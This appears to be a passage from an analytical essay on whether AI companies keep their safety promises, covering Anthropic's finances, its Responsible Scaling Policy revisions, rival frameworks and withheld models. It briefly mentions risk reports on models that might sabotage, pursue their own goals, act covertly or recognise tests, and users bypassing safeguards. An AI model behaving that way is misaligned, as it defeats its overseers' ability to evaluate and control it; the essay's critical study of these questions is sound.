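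Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing ordered years ahead, and on $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. It has responded by ordering far ahead, and its purchase commitments and leases now total about $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Nearly all of that is for computing and infrastructure.

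About $69.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's note on the filing. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would bring in $67.8 billion, slightly less than those payments, and Anthropic also has salaries to pay. So its revenue has to keep growing to cover what it has already ordered. Anthropic can still get out of some of the contracts, since roughly $213.8 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions that must first be met. But some agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, as Mills (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

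Anthropic could still pause despite these pressures. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover the next year's contractual payments twice with no revenue. It then offered investors about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. Outside shareholders would also struggle to overrule the founders, who hold just over half the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company could afford a painful delay of a few months, but probably not one of several years while rivals kept selling. Its contracts also make each further month of delay more expensive than it would be for a company with smaller commitments.

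Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models, and that capabilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as going further. He took it to mean that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and that it will slow down at the frontier only if the rest of the industry does too. This is close to the position of company A in the table, which would do better if both companies were careful but does not want to be careful alone. Since a prospectus has to list risks, this one may overstate how much Anthropic fears its competitors. Still, it would be strange for Anthropic to tell investors that it must stay ahead if it were prepared to stop competing.

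Competition has also started to affect prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Nolan thought this might reflect competitors' cheaper models. Cheaper models are good for customers, but in Klein and Leffler's terms they shrink the premium that gives a company something to lose.

However, losing a customer's trust costs Anthropic much more than that customer's current bill, because its customers' spending has grown quickly. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Rijo, which means that a typical group of customers was spending about nine times as much as it had a year earlier. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, and about 250 had each spent more than $10 million. These are large organisations with staff who can test what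 they buy, but they may not test for safety.

### Racing to the top

Amodei agrees that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but thinks the race to the top can offset it. In his November 2026 essay, he gives an example from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because they don't see it happen.

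In the two-company game, recruits are the ones who reward care, and they might do this better than customers would. A few hundred researchers can make a large difference to a frontier model, so losing them hurts the company. They understand the technology, have friends at several companies, and can see once they join whether the company is as careful as it claims. Customers who buy access to a model learn much less about how its maker behaves.

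The mechanism is more convincing than the evidence for it. Amodei is describing conversations at other companies, mostly after he had asked candidates to start them. Candidates turning down a job may also find it more comfortable to cite safety than money or a dislike of the manager. And a rival that becomes "interested" in a practice may copy only the part that candidates can see. It could win back some recruits with very little effort by publishing a policy, and leave the harder work of following it undone until someone inside the company notices.

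Safety frameworks are the most obvious practice to have spread. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The order fits Amodei's account, since these three companies compete for many of the same researchers. But governments were also asking for frameworks. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs that month, probably because of the deadline. Anthropic may still deserve credit for giving governments an example to point to, but Amodei describes a different kind of influence.

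Hiring data also seem to favor Anthropic. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. Anthropic also kept a larger share of its staff than OpenAI did. These figures gave rivals reason to worry, but they don't show why people moved. Anthropic was smaller than either company and growing fast, so it had many jobs to fill and many of their employees to recruit from, and its shares were rising in value. Better evidence that safety attracts staff would come from candidates who chose between similar offers, or from a company that dropped a safety practice and then found it harder to hire.

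The best-known survey of business customers from the same period came from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. It reported in mid-2025 that businesses chose models mainly for performance, and that only 11% had changed supplier in the past year. Growth in late 2026 seems to have followed a similar pattern. Mowshowitz attributed Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to three things that affect customers directly: users' dislike of several of its Opus models, complaints about how it retained data from its Fable model, and the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

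### What buyers will pay for

A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions has good reason to pay extra for one that does not invent account balances or leak personal data, because those failures would harm the bank itself. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop some other user from designing a weapon, because the victims would mostly be people who have never dealt with the bank.

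Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safeguard adds 5 to the price of a model. If it spares the buyer losses of 8, the buyer will pay for it. If another safeguard at the same price spares the buyer only 0.1 but spares other people 100, the buyer will prefer the cheaper model without it, even though it prevents far more harm. Economists call such losses to third parties negative externalities. Askell and colleagues expected AI companies to spend too little on preventing them for this reason, and added that even buyers who would gladly pay for safety often can't tell how safe a system is.

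A buyer may want a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology removed, because it will sometimes block legitimate ones too. Customers notice the mistaken refusals but not the attacks the filter prevents. A company that takes misuse seriously can therefore look slightly worse to its customers than one that doesn't.

Safety-focused companies were founded to prevent these harms to strangers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its most capable models have shown abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons, and that its safeguards are incomplete and users have bypassed them before, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Customers do not give a company a reason to prevent such harm, but courts could in principle do so by making it pay for the damage. However, a company cannot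 pay out more than it has, so one worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion of damage would bear at most a tenth of the loss. Insurance may not cover the rest, since Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported.

Buyers want some of the same things that everyone else needs. A model that hides its mistakes or ignores instructions is a nuisance to customers today and might endanger the world if it were much more capable. A company that learns to make models honest can sell the result. This is probably the best commercial argument for safety research, and it applies to a good part of the field. It does not apply to misuse, and it is weaker for what a company does with models it has not released. Anthropic says that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its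 research, including safety research. Customers cannot see that work, so they cannot choose a supplier based on it.

Buyers may also care about harm to strangers, or fear the embarrassment of being linked to a disaster. A government is better placed than most buyers to demand safety, because it answers to the potential victims and buys a lot of software. But large customers can push for less safety as well as more. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses, could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection.

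### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Markets should reward safety most readily when the danger falls on the buyer and someone trustworthy measures it. Los Angeles County came close to these conditions in January 1998, when it began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display at the entrance. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, one in the 80s a B and one in the 70s a C. Inspectors had scored restaurants before, but few diners saw the results.

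*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, found that after the change, inspection scores rose, restaurants' revenue became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. The fall in illness was too large to come only from diners switching to cleaner restaurants, so Jin and Leslie concluded that restaurants had become cleaner. The paper became a standard example of how giving customers information can make an industry safer without dictating how businesses operate.

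In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the illness figures, using more years of hospital data and separate records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades came in, so illness was bound to fall as the outbreak ended. When they ran the same comparison on other Southern California counties, which had not changed how they graded restaurants, they found the same apparent benefit. That is strong evidence against the 20% figure, because it shows that the comparison was picking up something other than the effect of grading.

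The criticism concerns illness and does not affect the finding that diners paid attention to the grades and that scores rose. But scores can rise because kitchens are cleaner, because restaurants have learned what inspectors look for, or because inspectors are reluctant to record an 89. Restaurants clearly responded to the reward, but it is uncertain whether anyone was healthier as a result.

AI companies have a harder time showing that they are safe than the restaurants did. A diner who gets food poisoning knows within days and may guess where it came from, but someone harmed by a weapon that a model helped to design might never learn that a model was involved. Unlike the restaurants, an AI company often decides who inspects it and on what terms. Graders who compete for its business may grade their clients leniently, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Ho, Ashwood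 and Handan-Nader could use hospitals' patient counts to correct the earlier study, but there is no long record of AI catastrophes to check a grade against.

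## Published safety promises: what they said, whether they were kept, how they changed

AI companies have made their most detailed promises in their safety frameworks. A framework specifies a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, a safeguard the company must then have in place, and a consequence if the safeguard is missing.

### How a framework works

Biological weapons are the best-developed example. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon with catastrophic potential. Testers ask the model technical questions, have specialists probe it, and sometimes run laboratory trials comparing novices who have its help with novices who don't. If the model has or may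 have reached the threshold, Anthropic turns on safeguards. These include classifiers, programs that scan conversations and block dangerous ones, and defences against theft of the model's weights, the internal numbers needed to run a copy.

The most important part of a safety promise for outsiders is what the company says it will do if a safeguard isn't ready. It could hold the model back, stop training better ones, or carry on and publish its reasons. Publishing reasons costs very little compared with stopping, which could cost billions of dollars.

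Tests also have to give early warning, because a model can pass a threshold between rounds. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic tested again after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after three months, and meant to leave a safety margin of a further sixfold increase. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities.

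Anthropic disclosed these lapses voluntarily and judged that they posed minimal risk. Outsiders would probably not have found them otherwise. But it responded partly by relaxing the rules, doubling the interval between tests to six months and dropping the numerical margin.

### The promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces what became of that promise. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly blank, hoping to fill them in as it learned more. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling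 Policy Version 2.2* still promised "not to train or deploy" any model that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

The promise always had an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to let the company lower its safeguards if any rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, although Anthropic would also press the US government to act. An ordinary race was now enough to release Anthropic from its promise. Williams and Freund found this in a footnote, and many people who praised the policy seem to have missed it.

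Anthropic has revised the policy eight times. Version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals' conduct; less frequent tests; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
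| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Promise to pause removed; Roadmap and Risk Reports added |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; Anthropic notes that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
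| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold changed again; fewer staff must see full Risk Reports |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2, for example, gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board.

The clearest case of Anthropic keeping its word came in May 2025. It could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model, Claude Opus 4, was below the threshold for biological weapons, so it turned on the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the RSP, believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse without a policy like it. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes how the policy led busy teams across the company to run the classifiers, keep their running costs down,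 handle customers' complaints and make partners use them too. Karnofsky is not impartial, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. But his account is detailed, and he admits he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Anthropic narrowed those safeguards eight days before turning them on. ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an engineer with authorised access to the weights. Anthropic argued that the danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeated the classifiers than from theft by one of a few capable employees. The argument is sensible, but Karnofsky adds that some colleagues had believed the company was aiming to stop such insiders, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available. Outsiders could have judged the technical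 argument more easily if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of that threshold, but said that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it dropped the threshold. It had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so the public lost less information than the timing suggests.

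### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections regardless. Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, which the old policy had reserved for more dangerous models, is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

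Anthropic accepts further duties in three situations, listed in an appendix on competitors. Two involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that would double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This is the promise, mentioned earlier, that lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
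- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless or Anthropic cannot tell whether its rivals are careful. Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. In the two-company game described earlier, Anthropic is offering to be careful if its rival is. This can work well between two companies that can observe each other, but with five or six companies, a single careless or secretive one cancels the offer. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but the policy leaves that choice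 to the company. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it did postpone a training run that November.

Anthropic added two things to make up for the lost promise. The first, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, research and policy. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments" and grades its own progress. Some goals have been easy to meet. By April, Anthropic had launched ambitious security research projects and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed ones. Other goals were harder, such as building, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*,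 it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with five months of outsiders' results. This is a creditable result, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on how the company's reasoning about misaligned models could fail, for instance if models are better at acting covertly, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained decisions about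 internal models in such a structured way.

### The argument for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that a company that pauses alone could make the world less safe. If a careful company stops while others carry on, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not have helped anyone and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

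That may well be true, but it was just as true in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky and published an introduction to them that year. In it, METR warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones did not, and suggested an exception for that case. Karnofsky does not claim that Anthropic was surprised. He writes that a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals, and that he wanted policies that would push companies to build safeguards, give regulators something to copy, and help people agree about the risks.

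If so, many outsiders gave Anthropic credit for a promise it hadn't quite made. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company like Ulysses to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. The company gained recruits and goodwill from appearing bound by the policy for more than two years.

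Anthropic also argues that it could not have met the higher standards alone. Anthropic (2026), the post announcing version 3.0, cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to come close to that in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting models so severely that the effect would be the same.

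But a promise to pause if safeguards aren't ready is meant for cases where they are hard to build, since otherwise no pause would be needed. The difficulty suggests that the pause would have been long, and a company might reasonably decide that a pause of several years would destroy it. In that case, Anthropic should have said in 2023 how long it was prepared to pause. A promise to delay for up to six months, say, would have sounded less impressive, but Anthropic could have kept it without leaving the frontier.

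The evidence of danger is less clear than Anthropic expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot show that the risk is low. But even after a large laboratory trial, it could not show that the risk is high, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish. Karnofsky fears that a company that stopped while the evidence was this unclear would seem to be raising a false alarm and would persuade nobody else to stop.

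This is a good reason to doubt that a pause would rally governments, but a weaker reason to carry on, because uncertainty about a danger does not reduce it. In May 2025 Anthropic faced the same uncertainty and turned on its safeguards, at what it calls a reasonable cost. The main difference by version 3.0 was that caution at the next level would be more burdensome.

Anthropic had also hoped that governments would take over. It says that some have begun to require companies to publish frameworks, but that American federal policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Critics reply that Anthropic helps to shape that policy. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic should press harder for strong regulation because it believes only collective action can solve the problem, and that its efforts in early 2026 fell short of what this belief implies. Anthropic has since done more. In his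 November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would include outside testing, evaluators inside companies and speed limits on AI that improves itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a new Roadmap goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of development. Amodei still calls a halt both infeasible and undesirable. If a lack of political will is what prevents a halt, telling governments this could make one less likely.

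Karnofsky argues that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced the company to pause or attempt the impossible, so its staff had a strong incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed it. He also thinks the policy drew effort away from dull, general improvements in security and towards a few measures against the theft of model weights.

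Anthropic had an incentive to judge its own thresholds leniently, because crossing one carried a penalty. It removed that incentive by removing the penalty. It could instead have kept the penalty and let someone else, such as an outside evaluator or the Trust, decide whether a threshold had been crossed. That would have been more painful, and few suitable organisations existed, but it would have stopped the company from judging itself while keeping the consequences in place.

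Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think being honest about that is better than a promise nobody will keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without the new reports.

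Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions, although he expects the new policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does. Responding to similar complaints, Karnofsky said he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. That is a fair point, but a company can mislead people without promising anything to any one of them.

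Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that any change is bad. This is good advice for an employee choosing the best policy. But outsiders want to know what the company will do next year, when it may judge the merits differently. A promise helps them only if the company will sometimes keep it even after deciding that breaking it would be better.

### The threshold arrives

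In February 2026, Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the old policy's highest thresholds within two years, but one of those thresholds came up much sooner.

Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that could compress two years of progress into one. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic had used the same measure for the highest of its old thresholds for AI research. In April the company clarified that it meant doubling progress in AI's capabilities, which is harder than doubling researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help, because a steady pace, it argued, gives less reason to expect AI to start improving itself ever faster.

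The August Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, a week after the July change took effect. In that report Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that it hadn't.

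On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had decided the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. Eight days earlier it had said that this might happen "imminently". Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where research is heading.

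Anthropic declared the threshold met before a released model had clearly reached it. This counts in its favour, because a company looking to escape a demanding promise would have kept arguing that 1.97 was less than 2. But the declaration now requires much less of Anthropic than it would have a year earlier. Anthropic had already planned most of what it must now do: ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems search for problems, systematic checks of how its models behave, and Risk Reports with outside review. Under the old policy, a model at this level would have required security against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not achieve in time without something like a pause.

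The old promise would probably have applied soon after Anthropic dropped it, unless the company had used its exception. In the new appendix, Anthropic promises to delay while it is in the lead, but that promise may not bind it either. It applies only if Anthropic expects to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build one. Anthropic does expect to have such a model, but competitors rarely supply that evidence.

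### The exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's framework began with similar limits. In December 2023 the company promised that, based on risk after safeguards, it would deploy only models rated "medium" or lower and continue developing only those rated "high" or lower. In April 2025 it rewrote the framework around two levels of capability, "high" and "critical". Models at either level need adequate safeguards before release, and models at the "critical" level also need them during development.

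The 2025 version also includes an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that real-world risks have changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders would learn that OpenAI was using the exception, while the others depend on OpenAI's own judgement.

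Google DeepMind was less precise. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that its recommended protections would be less valuable if only some developers used them, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Google DeepMind has a weaker excuse for this condition than its rivals, since Google's other businesses could pay for a long delay. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers and expanded the discussion of models that might resist human control.

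Anthropic widened its exception for rivals' actions in October 2024, Google DeepMind published its own in February 2025, and OpenAI followed that April. There is no proof that they copied one another, and METR had recommended something similar to all developers in 2023. Still, a race to the top should spread strict promises at least as readily as exceptions to them, and by the spring of 2025 none of the three companies promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did.

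### Promises that outsiders could check

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to have models tested before release, protect unreleased weights, let outsiders report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, and publish their systems' limits.

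Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average across the 16 companies was a little over half. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

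The study counted only what companies had disclosed, so the 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models, and some had no frontier model to protect. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published no description of it, and a company with poor security would score highly if it described that security well. The scores are therefore a better measure of openness than of safety. They do show that, two years on, the public could not verify compliance with about half of the promises companies had made to a government.

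The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, relies more on judgement. Independent experts grade each company using public information and the company's answers to a questionnaire, both collected by the institute. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other companies, including Meta and xAI, got Ds. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. The institute campaigned for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, so it is hardly neutral, and companies that are good at answering questionnaires may get better grades. The ranking is still useful because it shows that all three leaders did better than companies that talk less about safety, and that the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was much smaller than their reputations might suggest.

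Google has had trouble keeping a simpler promise, to be open about testing. It released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document, which was rather thin, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. Google said the early release was experimental, although the public could already use the model.

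OpenAI broke, or nearly broke, a bigger promise. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests.

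Even as written, the pledge was weaker than it sounded. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023. If its computing power trebled each year, that amount would be about 7% of the total a year later and less than 1% after three years. OpenAI also never said whether the team would get its share evenly or mostly at the end, so it could argue until July 2027 that it still had time, though this would be hard to argue now that the team no longer exists. The 20% figure helped OpenAI recruit researchers and impress the public in 2023, when the team had not yet received the computing power.

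### How the promises do on the four tests

Few of these promises required much of the companies when they made them. The main exception is Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, which took a large effort across the company and annoyed some customers. Anthropic's promise to pause could have been much harder to keep, but the company dropped it before it had to pause. OpenAI seems to have withheld most of the computing power it promised the superalignment team.

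An opportunistic company could have made nearly all of these promises. In 2023, when the thresholds looked distant, it would have promised to pause, and it would have rewritten the promise when they came close. A responsible company persuaded by Karnofsky's arguments might have done the same, so people disagree sharply about what the rewriting reveals. Suppose someone was 60% confident in January 2026 that Anthropic was responsible, and thought an opportunist would drop the promise 95% of the time. If they think a responsible company would drop it 80% of the time, their confidence should fall only to about 56%. If they think a responsible company would drop it half the time, their confidence should fall to 44%. Williams and Freund are closer to the first estimate, and Mowshowitz is closer to the second.

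Anthropic cannot easily reverse its policy in secret, because it must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It has also kept every old version online. But it can reverse the policy without anyone else's agreement, since the board approves changes after consulting the Trust, which cannot veto them. OpenAI's duty to announce any use of its exception also guards against secrecy, but does just as little to stop the company from changing its mind. The 20% pledge had no such disclosure requirement, and the public learned of its failure from departing staff and a journalist.

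Outsiders can see at once if a Risk Report is late, and with some effort they can check whether classifiers still block dangerous questions. They can't easily see whether Anthropic has a lead, whether its logs cover everything, or whether progress has doubled. METR had far more access than the public to assess the last of these, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers, which is a real safety concern but also a reason any company would give for protecting its trade secrets.

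## Giving up revenue: withheld models, refused contracts and delays

Giving up money for safety is better evidence of responsibility than publishing a policy, provided a less responsible company would have kept the money. Amodei says Anthropic has done this many times. In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its warnings, such as signing computing deals worth $500 billion and spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. In a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei listed choices that he argued had cost Anthropic a lot and far outweighed Calvin's examples. They included delaying a model called Mythos, putting strict biological safeguards on Claude, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the Pentagon.

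Both men picked examples that suited them, so counting the examples won't settle the argument. Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's choices were expensive, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

### The first Claude

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not open it to customers until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Launching second may have cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months, and many people came to use its name for any chatbot.

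However, a sacrifice should be judged by what the company expected to lose when it made the decision. In 2022 almost nobody expected a chatbot to become as popular as ChatGPT did. OpenAI called it a "research preview", and several of the people who built it later told MIT Technology Review that its success had surprised them. Anthropic probably didn't foresee this either. The company had also raised $580 million that April, so it could do without sales for a while, and its small staff would have struggled to serve millions of users.

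Google made a similar choice at about the same time. It demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but was still keeping it from the general public in 2022. CNBC reported that December that, after ChatGPT came out, Google's leaders told staff the company had to be more careful than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. This is an ordinary commercial worry, and few people take Google's decision as proof that it puts safety first. Anthropic may have had better reasons, but outsiders have only Anthropic's account of them.

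### Mythos Preview

The next model Anthropic conspicuously withheld was far more valuable. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, said the model was unusually good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. On 9 June it began selling Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

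Anthropic therefore gave up about two months of general sales. It has not said how much those sales would have been worth, but its revenue for that quarter was $11.6 billion, so even a modest increase from a better model would have brought in hundreds of millions of dollars.

The danger was real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Giving defenders a head start was a sensible response.

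Withholding the model may also have been good business. Anthropic was short of computing power for much of 2026, so it would have lost less by withholding a large model, because it could use the chips to serve customers of its other models. The selected organisations were the kind of large customers Anthropic wanted. An ordinary company might also have hesitated to sell a powerful hacking tool for fear of lawsuits or a government ban.

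### When restraint sells the product

A company that says its model is too dangerous to sell also signals to customers that the model is very good. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 because people might misuse it, and critics called the decision a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had no products at the time, so it got publicity from the delay without losing any sales.

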